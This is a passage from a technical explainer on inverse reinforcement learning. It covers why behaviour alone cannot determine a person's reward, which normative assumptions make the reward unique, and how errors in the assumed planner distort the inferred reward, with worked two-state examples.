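The two results above have proofs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any "reasonable" pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, Occam's razor would actively favour the wrong answers. They could hardly prove this, since a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and finding one would come close to solving the whole problem. They support the conjecture with three informal arguments.

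One argument is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail. Ariely and colleagues found that people would pay more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their own social security numbers, an effect psychologists call anchoring bias. A reasonable planner must include anchoring and also specify how strong it is for each person and each product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judging a decision to be irrational feels easy, as recognising a face does, but neither is easy to write as a program.

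Another argument is that people judge rationality differently even when they consider the same policy. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A division of someone's behaviour into goals and mistakes would therefore contain information about whoever made the division as well as the person being judged.

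Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that philosophers and economists have long tried to derive what people want from what they do, without finding a simple method that others accept. The most explicit attempt, the economic theory of revealed preference, assumes that people choose rationally. If someone fails to reach a goal that she could have reached, the theory implies that she didn't want to reach it.

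### Other measures of simplicity

The proofs depend on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the claim about reasonable pairs is plainly false in some languages. For example, we could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair requires a very long program. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a constant, but that constant depends on the languages and can be arbitrarily large.

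They therefore restrict their results to languages in which the steps of the proof are short, and leave open what makes a language reasonable in general. The restriction seems mild, since the steps only involve running a function, comparing two actions, searching for a maximum and changing a sign. The designer of the special language, by contrast, would already have to know the reasonable pair to assign it a symbol.

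Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't count how long a program takes to run, which seems to favour the degenerate pairs unfairly. The greedy planner evaluates the reward of every action before choosing one, and each evaluation runs the whole policy again, so with four actions it does four times as much work as the agent itself. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that count this time. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so quadrupling the time adds only 2 bits. The other adds the running time itself, which could be a large penalty.

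Neither measure affects the indifferent pair, whose planner runs the policy once and ignores the reward. The greedy pair is also unaffected if planners can read the reward's source code. Its planner can then check whether the code has the form "run π and compare". If so, it runs π once and returns the resulting action, which takes only slightly longer than running the policy alone. Otherwise, it evaluates every action as before.

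Requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple would not help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy planner is a single search. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex, which would exclude all three pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that other degenerate pairs can divide the complexity in any proportion, by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

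In the two-state example, suppose the planner always stays in s1, whatever the reward, but acts greedily in s0. A reward of 1 for switching in s0 and 0 for everything else then explains the agent's behaviour. A robot maximising that reward would leave s1 whenever it got there, to switch again from s0, and would earn nothing under the true reward. Dividing the states the other way happens to give the agent's true reward, but only because the example is so small. The constructed pair may not be the simplest that meets the new requirement, but nothing suggests that a reasonable pair would be simpler.

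### Could the reasonable pair be the simplest?

Critics have found a gap in the informal arguments. Perhaps people behave as they do because something like a planner in the brain acts on something like a reward. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might then contain both and run the planner on the reward. Every degenerate pair would have to include that program to compute π, so it would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair. All the proofs would still hold, because a pair can be within c bits of the simplest and still be longer than it.

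The argument for the conjecture does have a gap. A reasonable pair may be extremely complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the simplest program for the same behaviour, which would also be extremely complex. Showing that the pair contains information the policy lacks isn't enough either. The shortest program that prints a million digits of √2 contains a method for calculating square roots, which the digits don't contain, so a program can contain information its output lacks and still be the shortest. The history of failed attempts is not strong evidence against simplicity, since physicists have not finished finding the laws of nature either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

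The best defence of the conjecture is based on the person's mistakes. From the reasonable pair, we can compute her policy and also, for every situation, how far her choice falls short of what would serve her goals. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the shortest program that computes both. This program must be longer than the degenerate pairs unless there is a short method for calculating the mistakes from the policy. With such a method, including the mistakes would add almost nothing to the program's length, and the critics could be right.

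For the agent with the habit of staying put, such a method would have to work out that staying is a mistake in s0 but not in s1. The policy treats the two states identically, so the observer needs at least one extra bit of information to distinguish them. A person's behaviour is far richer and might contain traces of her mistakes, such as complaints and attempts to change, but whether those traces are enough is an open question.

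The comparison with physics also has limits. We can divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in degenerate ways, for instance into an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that happens. Any division will do for predicting that history. But a robot that is supposed to serve someone's goals has to use the reward separately from the planner, so a wrong division does harm even if its predictions are perfect. A law of physics can also be tested repeatedly, because it acts on a new state at every moment. A person's planner acts only on her one reward function, so an observer sees a single output of the planner and never sees its input.

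Even if the critics are right about the degenerate pairs, the negated version of the reasonable pair is still within a few bits of it in complexity. An observer choosing between the two by simplicity would be relying on that small difference to avoid serving the opposite of what the person wants.

Some researchers have tried to improve on simplicity by changing what has to be simple. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal is easier to describe than any program that achieves it equally well. The rewards in the degenerate pairs do not qualify as goals by this standard. A reward for following π takes as long to describe as π. A reward of zero is easy to describe, but every trivial program achieves it equally well. The agent does as badly as possible on a negated reward, so trivial programs do better.

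The measure has to count computing time, because otherwise the program "search for the policy that maximises this reward" would never be much longer than the reward. With time included, the complexities of the policy and the reward can differ greatly. For example, checking whether a chess position is checkmate is quick, but reaching checkmate against a strong opponent takes a lot of calculation. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* similarly proposes comparing the complexity of an agent's behaviour with that of the simplest utility function that matches it. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes a protocol that would learn a user's values and act on them, though this remains a hypothesis.

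Kosoy's definition excludes the degenerate pairs by assuming that an agent's goal is something it is good at achieving. This is a substantial assumption about the planner, and it will sometimes misdescribe people. For example, if someone has pursued a bad habit with great ingenuity for years, a reward function that favours the habit may be the shortest good account of her behaviour.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a related approach and defines an agent as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it optimises that function. This lets us compare candidate functions from a limited list. If any function is allowed, the logarithm of the agent's own policy is always a candidate reward, and for a soft-optimal planner it predicts every choice probability exactly.

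### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which behaviour cannot supply, about which rewards are likely or what counts as a mistake. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong defines a normative assumption more exactly as anything that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs, (p,R) and (p′,R′), that produce the same policy. Future observations cannot distinguish between such pairs, but a prior over pairs can, as can the assumption that the agent is fully rational.

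Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. Here the person's behaviour is what is, and her reward is what a helper ought to pursue. The comparison fits the helper's situation well, but it is less clear that it fits the question of what the person wants, since many people would consider that a fact about her.

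A commenter called Veedrac pressed this objection. Even if the functions −p and −R are as simple as p and R, a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes may not be as simple as one who pursues bad outcomes and fails at every step. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. We can choose a scale on which hotter objects get lower numbers, and we can't reject that scale on grounds of simplicity, but some objects really are hotter than others.

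Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019) that a person's preferences are an interpretation that others choose to adopt, not a fact about the person. He was extending the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of treating an object as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. Armstrong argues that people interpret one another with an evolved capacity for empathy, which makes certain interpretations seem obvious. An AI without that capacity could predict human behaviour perfectly and conclude that everyone is fully rational, and in his view it would not be mistaken.

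The theorems don't settle this disagreement, because their conclusion, that behaviour doesn't determine the reward, would be true whether preferences were interpretations or facts about the brain. If preferences are facts, someone who studied the brain might discover them, and the missing assumption would be a scientific theory of how brains represent goals. No discovery could be enough if they are interpretations. But Veedrac's objection does expose a limit of the negation result, which is a proof about abstract functions and doesn't establish that the two kinds of person are equally likely to exist.

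People agree about many of one another's mistakes. Almost everybody considers anchoring a bias, not a real preference for paying prices close to a random number. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Behaviour alone can't have led people to the same conclusions, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from it. Their agreement doesn't show that those assumptions are correct. The differences that Miller found between Americans and Indians suggest that some of the assumptions come from culture.

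Armstrong tries to identify some of these assumptions in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017). He imagines three versions of the anchoring experiment in which people pay different amounts for the same product. In the first they hear a random number, in the second the seller insults or compliments them, and in the third the seller does so while the whole world watches. Armstrong would call the behaviour a bias when the cause is a random number and perfectly rational when it is a public insult, with the private insult somewhere in between. The behaviour is the same in all three versions, but our judgement of it depends on whether we think its cause is the kind of thing people care about.

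He concludes that a theory of rationality is mostly a theory of what shouldn't matter. Somebody who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch isn't inconsistent, because we accept that the time of day affects what people want to eat. A commenter on the post applied the same reasoning to money pumps, sequences of trades that leave an inconsistent person steadily poorer. Economists often treat a money pump as proof of irrationality, but someone who enjoyed the trades would be paying for a pleasure, like anyone who keeps buying cinema tickets.

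Another possible assumption is that people's expressions of regret are accurate. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong considers someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. If her statements are accurate, she prefers the sword. But their accuracy doesn't show that she is rational. She might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at pursuing her goals that she tells the truth by mistake.

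More behaviour helps here, because the assumption gives the observer something to compare it with. If she repeatedly tries to get the sword and always says she wanted it, the simplest remaining explanation is that she is rational in both respects. So simplicity can help once a normative assumption is in place. But the assumption is only roughly right. People hide their disappointment with a relative's present, and some people regret almost everything they do. Listing the exceptions would require further assumptions about when to believe what people say, and asking people about the exceptions would only produce more statements to interpret.

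A normative assumption can be much simpler than the reward it identifies. Armstrong describes a procedure that scans an agent's code for one component that turns histories into numbers and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it can verify that the agent always acts by running the second component on the first, it returns the first as the reward. Otherwise it returns zero. The procedure can be short even when the reward is very complex. It can't work for every program, because no general method can determine what an arbitrary program does. It would also return zero for a human brain, which isn't divided into two such components.

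Armstrong hopes to find a more elaborate procedure that works for people, with as many assumptions about human psychology as it needs. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes his later agenda as starting with partial preferences, which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The agenda would combine these into a single utility function. Looking inside an agent can reveal differences that don't show in its choices, such as whether a poker player calls to win money or to lose it to someone she likes, but only if the observer can tell what the agent's internal parts represent. Steven Byrnes raised this difficulty in a comment to Armstrong, suggesting that even a perfect model of a brain would be no help without a function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences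 and biases.

Such a function might not have a single correct output. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that people approximately maximise any reward function, on the grounds that they have limited capacity to reason, hold values they can't measure against each other, and construct many of their preferences as they go along. If that is right, dividing a person into one planner and one reward is itself a normative assumption, and every pair in this section depends on it.

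## Assumptions that make the reward unique

An observer who assumes a particular planner still faces ambiguity about the reward. For a soft-optimal agent with β = 1 and known beliefs and discount, the reward is r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], where v assigns one free number to each state. The agent's behaviour in one environment gives no information about v. Each assumption below either specifies v or restricts the reward enough for the observer to calculate it. The agent's behaviour can contradict some of these assumptions, while others are consistent with any behaviour.

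Most of these assumptions determine the reward only up to an additive constant, which rarely matters. Adding c to every reward raises every value by c/(1−γ) and doesn't change the agent's choices, unless the agent can end the task early. A reward counts as unique here if it is determined up to this constant.

### The same agent in several environments

Suppose an agent's reward stays the same while the dynamics change, and the agent knows both sets of dynamics. The observer watches the soft-optimal agent from the two-state example in its original environment, then again after the two actions swap effects in s0. Neither action in s0 earns anything, so the agent's choice there depends only on where they lead. Before the swap it chose "switch" in s0 with probability 0.586, and after the swap it chooses "stay" with that probability. Its behaviour in s1 doesn't change.

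The observer knows these probabilities but not the agent's values. Call the values v0 and v1 in the original environment and w0 and w1 after the swap. Both environments must give the same reward for each state and action, so the observer can equate the two versions of the reward formula:

- s0, stay: −0.88 + v0 − 0.5v0 = −0.53 + w0 − 0.5w1
- s0, switch: −0.53 + v0 − 0.5v1 = −0.88 + w0 − 0.5w0
- s1, stay: −0.23 + v1 − 0.5v1 = −0.23 + w1 − 0.5w1
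- s1, switch: −1.58 + v1 − 0.5v0 = −1.58 + w1 − 0.5w0

The equation for staying in s1 gives v1 = w1, and the one for switching in s1 then gives v0 = w0. After these substitutions, both equations for s0 reduce to v1 − v0 = 0.70, so only v0 remains free. The formula then gives a reward of 0.5v0 + 0.12 for staying in s1 and 0.5v0 − 0.88 for each of the other three actions. For any v0, staying in s1 earns exactly 1 more than any other action, so this reward equals the agent's true reward plus a constant.

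Cao and colleagues proved the general version. Two soft-optimal agents share a reward but face different dynamics, different discounts or both. The observer can recover the reward if constant functions are the only solutions of

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

where the tildes mark the second environment. This is a system of |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, and the condition holds when its rank is 2|S| − 1. In the example there are four unknowns and the rank is 3. Rolland and colleagues developed linear-algebraic tests of this sort in 2022.

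The environments must differ in enough state-action pairs to make the reward unique. If only the dynamics change, each pair whose transitions differ adds at most one equation about the values, so at least |S| − 1 pairs must change. In a world with ten states, that means at least nine pairs.

They must also differ by enough that small errors in the observer's estimates don't become large errors in the result. Suppose the observer's estimate of how often the agent chooses "stay" in s0 after the swap is 1% too high. The value gap calculated from the equation for that action is then wrong by 0.02. If, instead of a swap, the only change is that "stay" in s0 leads to s1 one time in a hundred, the same 1% error shifts the estimated gap by 2, almost three times its true size. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to small errors, as well as whether they have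 a unique solution.

Changing the discount instead of the dynamics identifies the reward in the two-state example, where any two different discounts are enough, but not in every environment. For example, if a nurse alternates between day and night shifts whatever she does, adding any amount to the reward of every night shift changes the value of all her plans equally. Her choices therefore can't reveal how much she likes nights compared with days, however patient she is. An observer would also need two people with the same goals and different, known discounts, who may be hard to find. A study by Yao and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust cite, shows that experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discounts.

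An observer needs to see a strictly optimal agent in more environments to identify its reward, because each choice shows only which action is best. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. Representational ambiguity arises when different rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so no experiment can remove it. Experimental ambiguity remains only because the observer hasn't tried environments that would tell the rewards apart.

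An observer who can design the environments can remove the experimental part with gambles. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and scale it so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. To measure another state's reward x, the observer offers the agent a choice between staying in that state forever and a gamble that leads to the best state forever with probability p and otherwise to the worst state forever. The agent takes the gamble if p is greater than x. Ten such choices, each with p chosen to halve the range of possible values, determine x to within a thousandth. The reward's original zero point and scale remain unknown because they are representational.

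These methods are most credible in a laboratory or a simulation, where the experimenter can change the dynamics and give the agent time to learn them. In ordinary life, whatever changes the dynamics may change the reward too. For example, a driver may buy less petrol after a new tax because petrol costs more, or because she resents the tax.

An observer can sometimes tell from the data that the assumption is false. If the agent in the example behaves as before in s1, then under any fixed reward it can only respond to the swap in s0 by exchanging the probabilities of the two actions or leaving them unchanged. No fixed reward would explain an agent that began choosing evenly in s0, so the observer would know that its goals had changed, that it misunderstood the dynamics or that it wasn't soft-optimal.

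### A deadline

A deadline can replace a second environment as a way to identify the reward. An agent with one step left has no future to consider, so its choices depend only on the immediate reward. Its earlier choices then show how much it values what comes later. The observer has to assume that the reward doesn't change over time and that the agent knows when the task ends.

Suppose a soft-optimal agent in the two-state example starts in s0 and takes two steps, and then the episode ends. On the last step, it chooses both actions equally often in s0, so their rewards there must be equal. In s1 it stays 73.1% of the time, so staying must earn 1 more than switching. The observer still doesn't know how the rewards in s0 compare with those in s1.

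The agent's choices one step earlier provide the answer. In s0 it switches 57.7% of the time, and since the immediate rewards there are equal, this preference must come from the value of the next state. The log-odds are 0.31, so at a discount of 0.5, being in s1 for the last step is worth 0.62 more than being in s0. With one step left, the value of s0 is its reward plus log 2 (0.69), and the value of s1 is the reward for switching there plus log(1 + e) (1.31). The log terms alone differ by 0.62, so switching in s1 must earn the same reward as either action in s0. The observer has now recovered the whole reward, except for the constant, from a two-step task.

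*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows that in a deterministic environment where the agent can get from any state and action to any other, behaviour under a long enough deadline identifies the reward if and only if the environment is aperiodic. An environment is periodic if the lengths of all its round trips share a common factor greater than 1. The nurse's environment is periodic because she can return to a night shift only after an even number of shifts. A single state where the agent can stay put makes the environment aperiodic. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze should let it stay still.

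Random dynamics can make it impossible to identify the reward from behaviour. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the next state is random whatever the agent does, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent can't make that state more likely, so it chooses all its actions equally often, just as it would if every state had the same reward. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random dynamics. Conditions like those of Kim and colleagues are enough if, from every state, the agent has as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states, and the observer knows how much the agent values each state when the task ends.

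*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether the reward is unique in any finite environment with a deadline. The test collects the equations for every time step and every state the agent can reach, then calculates the dimension of the set of reward changes that leave the policy unchanged. If the dimension is 1, the only such change is adding a constant, so the reward is unique up to that constant. The calculation takes polynomial time.

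One experiment used a five-by-five grid with a 15-step deadline, where each move succeeded 90% of the time. The reward was unique from any starting cell, but not when the agent lost the option of staying in the same cell. An agent that has to move at every step alternates between the black and white squares of a chequerboard, so it can't change how often it gets a bonus for landing on black. The reward was also not unique when the agent started in a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter, because the rewards in the strip could be changed without affecting the policy.

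Games, laboratory tasks and fixed-term contracts have known deadlines. But the observer has to estimate a separate policy for every number of steps remaining, which takes many repetitions of the task. A person whose interest fades during a long task would violate the assumption of a fixed reward.

### A known reward for one action

Economists usually observe people in one environment, without a deadline that would help identify their rewards. Since Hotz and Miller's 1993 work, economists have often assumed that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that this is exactly enough, because the policy does not determine one number per state.

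If the anchor action in state s is b and its reward is g(s), the reward formula becomes

v(s) − γE[v(s′)|s,b] = g(s) − log π(b|s)

Each state has one such equation, and together the equations have only one solution when the discount is below 1. In the two-state example, suppose the observer correctly assumes that switching earns nothing in either state. Then v0 − 0.5v1 = 0.53 and v1 − 0.5v0 = 1.58, which gives v0 = 1.76 and v1 = 2.46. With these values, the formula gives rewards of 0 for staying in s0 and 1 for staying in s1. The anchor also fixes the zero point, so the constant is known.

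A wrong anchor distorts the rewards of the other actions. The error in v(s) is the discounted sum of the errors in g that an agent would encounter if it started in s and always took the anchor action. The error is harmless if g is wrong by the same amount in every state, since every reward then shifts by that amount. But if the observer assumes that staying earns nothing, g is right in s0 and 1 too low in s1. An agent that stays in s1 encounters that error at every step, so v1 is too low by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. That is why the assumption made entering s1 look like a gain of 1 and leaving it look like a loss of 2. With a discount of 0.99, the apparent gain would be 99 and the apparent loss 100.

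No record of behaviour in that environment can reveal the mistake, because once the anchors are fixed, there are as many unknown rewards as free numbers in the policy, and every choice of anchors fits perfectly. The evidence for an anchor must come from elsewhere. It is most convincing when one action amounts to doing nothing and has the same consequences for the person in every state. A firm may not meet this condition, since it still has fixed costs when it does nothing, and those may depend on its size.

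*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the method for cases without a suitable anchor action. The observer chooses weights μ(a|s) and assumes a value for the weighted average reward in each state, Σ μ(a|s)r(s,a) = g(s). Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor method. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this assumption determines a unique reward. An ordinary classifier estimates the policy, and ordinary regressions estimate the Q-function of an agent that follows μ with reward log π(a|s) − g(s). Subtracting each state's μ-average from those Q-values and adding g(s) gives the reward.

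This lets researchers use measurements from outside the choice data. Suppose a doctor's reward is a health outcome, and a separate dataset records patients' conditions and outcomes under the same pattern of treatment. The mean outcome for each condition is then the average reward, even if nobody recorded the treatments. The generalised method was also more stable than an earlier anchor-action method in experiments where people rarely took the anchor action.

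Setting the average reward to zero in every state is as much a claim about the agent's reward as any anchor is. In the two-state example, it gives 0.125 for switching in s0, −0.125 for staying there, 0.625 for staying in s1 and −0.625 for leaving it. The agent would then seem to dislike staying in s0, although it doesn't mind doing so.

### Restrictions on the form of the reward

If the reward depends on the state but not on the action, most shaped versions of it are impossible. The term that shaping adds normally varies with the action, because different actions lead to different states. The log-odds of two actions in the same state then depend only on where they lead:

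log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = γ(E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,a′])

Suppose an agent in the two-state example gets a reward of 1 for every step that starts in s1, whichever action it takes. In both states it chooses the action leading to s1 62.2% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are 0.5, so V(s1) − V(s0) = 1. Both states offer the same two destinations, so this difference in value must come from the reward, which is 1 higher in s1.

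Fu and colleagues used state-only rewards in 2018 to learn goals that would transfer to new dynamics. Cao and colleagues found Fu's condition for uniqueness unclear about the role of actions and, on some readings, too weak. They derived an exact condition for environments that are deterministic or have enough independent actions. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either in one step from the same state, and the reward is unique exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The nurse example fails this condition too, because there is no shift after which both a day and a night are possible.

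The original agent from the two-state example doesn't have a state-only reward, since it gets 1 for staying in s1 and 0 for leaving. An observer who assumed it did would know from its behaviour that the assumption was wrong. The agent's choices in s0 imply a value gap of 0.70 and its choices in s1 imply a gap of 2.70, and no single pair of values fits both.

Including the agent's last action in the state turns any reward for an action into a reward for the state that follows. This preserves the assumption that reward depends only on the state, but it brings the ambiguity back. In the two-state example, the enlarged states that the agent can enter from s0 are not linked to those it can enter from s1. Each group has its own free constant, so there are two free numbers again. The assumption is informative only if the agent finds actions neither pleasant nor unpleasant in themselves. This may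 be reasonable for a chess player, who cares about the result and not about moving the pieces, but not for someone doing tiring work.

Another common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a route's length, traffic and scenery, with unknown weights. Shaped versions of the reward then remain possible only if some choice of weights produces them. Shehab and colleagues revisited a grid where the reward had not been unique because the agent could only move upwards along part of the left side. They added a burger restaurant and a charging station, and assumed that the reward depended only on the agent's distance from each. The reward became unique in all four layouts they tried. In three of them, even the constant was known, because no combination of the two distances was the same in every cell.

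A long list of features may leave the ambiguity in place, while a short one may omit something the agent cares about. If no weights reproduce the policy, the observer learns that the list is inadequate. But an omitted feature can occur together with a listed one, and the observer may then credit the listed feature with its effect. If drivers avoid a hilly road because it is poorly lit, an observer whose list includes hills but not lighting will conclude that they dislike hills.

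Some methods don't require the features in advance. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents whose goals change during a task, such as a robot that explores, then looks for water, then goes home. If the reward can change at every step, it has a separate unknown value for every state at every step. They choose the reward that explains the policy with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period of constant reward until no single reward can explain the policy throughout it, then starting another. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes.

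This preference rules out the log-policy reward in most tasks with a deadline, because the policy usually changes as the deadline approaches even when the goal doesn't. In the two-step example, the agent switched in s0 with probability 0.577 at the first step and 0.5 at the second, so the log-policy reward would have to change between the steps, while the true reward stays the same.

The algorithm needed millions of demonstrations even on an artificial 50-step task with 25 grid cells, five actions and five changes of reward. It found all five changes when given either the exact policy or an estimate from 8 million recorded trajectories. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1, because a noisy estimate of the policy is consistent with simpler explanations.

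They also tried a low-rank assumption, under which the rewards at all time steps are combinations of a few unknown features. Finding the smallest number of features is computationally hard, so they used a standard approximation. It recovered the two features built into the task, a home and a water source. They then used the learned reward to predict behaviour in a grid with new barriers. The true agent's behaviour had an average log-likelihood of −1.252 under these predictions, compared with −1.250 under predictions from the true reward and −1.324 under predictions from a method that assumed a constant reward.

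These results show that preferring simple rewards works when the true reward is simple, as it was designed to be here. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay don't prove that the simplest reward is unique or that it is the agent's own. If a person's priorities shifted gradually, her reward would change at every step, and the first method would divide her day into too few periods.

### Beliefs

All of these calculations use the dynamics that the agent believes in. Rational expectations is the assumption that these beliefs match the real dynamics. Even if the observer also knows the discount, one number per state remains free, so the observer still needs one of the other assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 paper by Abbring and Daljord showing that with rational expectations and certain restrictions on the reward, the observer can infer the discount too.

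Rational expectations are most plausible for choices that people make often and whose results they see quickly. A commuter probably knows how long her usual route takes, but few householders know the chance that their street will flood. People also need time to learn about a change, which complicates methods that compare behaviour before and after it.

Suppose the agent in the two-state example doesn't notice the swap in s0. It keeps choosing "switch" there with probability 0.586, although this now keeps it in s0. An observer who assumes that it knows about the swap will equate the reward formulas as before and find that v0 = v1. Up to a constant, the inferred reward is then the logarithm of the policy:

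| State | Action | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | stay | 0 | 0 |
| s0 | switch | 0 | 0.35 |
| s1 | stay | 1 | 0.65 |
| s1 | switch | 0 | −0.70 |

The equations have a unique solution, and it fits the behaviour in both environments perfectly. But it implies that the agent likes switching in s0 for its own sake, when the agent was only trying to reach s1.

An observer who already knows the reward can instead infer the agent's beliefs, as economists have done with tennis players' serves. The policy usually has too few free parameters to determine the beliefs, so the economists also assumed that the beliefs took a particular form.

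### The planner behind every assumption

For each assumption, the table lists what remains undetermined if it is true, and whether choices alone could show that it is false. The entries are for a soft-optimal agent with a known β, except where they mention a strictly optimal agent. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is usually undetermined too.

| Assumption | What remains open | Could choices contradict it? | Most believable when |
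|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward, two different dynamics | A constant, if the dynamics differ in enough places | Yes | An experimenter makes the change and the agent has time to learn it |
| Same reward, two discounts | A constant, unless the environment is periodic or the actions have too little effect | Yes | Two groups differ only in patience |
| Strictly optimal agent, environments of the observer's choice | A constant and the scale | Yes | The agent is a program in a simulation |
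| Fixed reward and a known deadline | A constant, if the environment is aperiodic and the actions have enough effect | Yes | The task is a short game or experiment |
| Known reward for an anchor action | Nothing | No | One action amounts to doing nothing |
| Reward depends only on the state | A constant, if links connect all the states | Yes | Actions have no cost or pleasure of their own |
| Known features | Often only a constant, or nothing | Yes | The list is short and complete |
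| Fewest changes or fewest features | Varies; no general guarantee | No | Goals are stable for long periods |
| Rational expectations | One number per state | Not in one environment | Choices are frequent and feedback is quick |
| Known reward, unknown beliefs | Some of the beliefs, unless their form is restricted | Sometimes | The rules of a game define the reward |

Every row depends on a planner, because the observer has to know how the agent turns rewards into choices to infer rewards from choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that a normalisation such as an anchor still selects one reward when the planner is wrong, but that reward may not be the agent's.

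The original two-environment data show how this can happen. An observer who assumes that the agent is soft-optimal infers, up to a constant, a reward of 1 for staying in s1 and 0 for everything else. An observer who assumes that it is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 can solve the corresponding equations, with optimal advantages in place of log-probabilities, and infers 0.70 for staying in s1, −0.30 for leaving it and 0 for both actions in s0. Each reward is unique given its planner, and the two reward-planner pairs predict identical behaviour both before and after the swap. The observers disagree about whether the agent dislikes leaving s1 in itself, and the data favour neither view.

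Observing the agent in a third environment might show which of these two planners is right. But more environments do not remove the limit set by the no-free-lunch theorem, because an unknown planner may respond differently to each one.

Some of the alternative explanations are natural ones. An agent would behave the same way before and after the swap if it had a fixed habit, failed to notice the swap, or enjoyed the actions themselves. Observing the agent in more environments would not distinguish habit from enjoyment, because a soft-optimal agent whose reward is the logarithm of its policy follows that policy under any dynamics.

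## Wrong and learned planner models: error theorems and simulated agents

An observer who assumes the wrong planner may infer the wrong reward, and no planner model fits people exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) cites a study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data generated with the standard planners. Better psychology would steadily improve the inferences if a slightly wrong model always gave a slightly wrong reward, but no achievable improvement would make the inferences trustworthy if a tiny error could reverse the inferred goal.

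### Which errors each model tolerates

Let g be the agent's real planner and f the one the observer assumes. With unlimited data the observer learns the policy g(R), then looks for a reward R̂ that explains it, so that

f(R̂) = g(R)

Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every such R̂ is equivalent to the true reward R. They also require that f can reproduce every policy g produces, and that f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct. They take equivalence to mean either that R̂ and R have the same optimal policies in the environment or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

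The observer in effect replaces R with another reward t(R), chosen so that f(t(R)) = g(R). The model f therefore tolerates g exactly when t never changes anything that matters. Three kinds of change preserve the ranking of policies: potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplying the reward by a positive number. The first two don't affect a noisy agent's policy, so by the stronger standard the only error that either noisy model tolerates is a wrong β, which amounts to rescaling the reward.

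The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more by the weaker standard. The observer finds the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often. Suppose the agent in the two-state example takes the best action 90% of the time in each state, however bad the alternative is. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers an advantage of −2.2 for the wrong action in both states, when the true advantages are −0.5 and −1.5. A robot with the inferred reward would still go to s1 and stay there. But if it were equally likely to start in either state and had to choose between always staying and always switching, it would be indifferent, although always staying is better by the true reward.

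A soft-optimal agent can violate even the weaker guarantee, because it values having several acceptable options and may take a worse action to keep them. Suppose the rewards in the two-state example are instead 0.3 for staying in s1, −10 for leaving it, and 0 for both actions in s0. An agent that maximised reward alone would switch to s1 and stay there. The soft-optimal agent has only one tolerable action in s1, so it earns almost no entropy bonus there, and with β = 1 it stays in s0 about 57% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that s0 is the better state.

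The optimal model tolerates no errors by either standard. It assumes that every action the agent ever takes is one of the best, so an agent that makes occasional mistakes in every situation would seem indifferent to everything.

| What the observer gets wrong | Assumes an optimal agent | Assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent | Assumes a soft-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | Has no β | Ranking of policies still right | Ranking of policies still right |
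| Pattern of mistakes, though the best actions remain the most frequent | No guarantee | Optimal policies still right | Optimal policies right only in special cases |
| Discount | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
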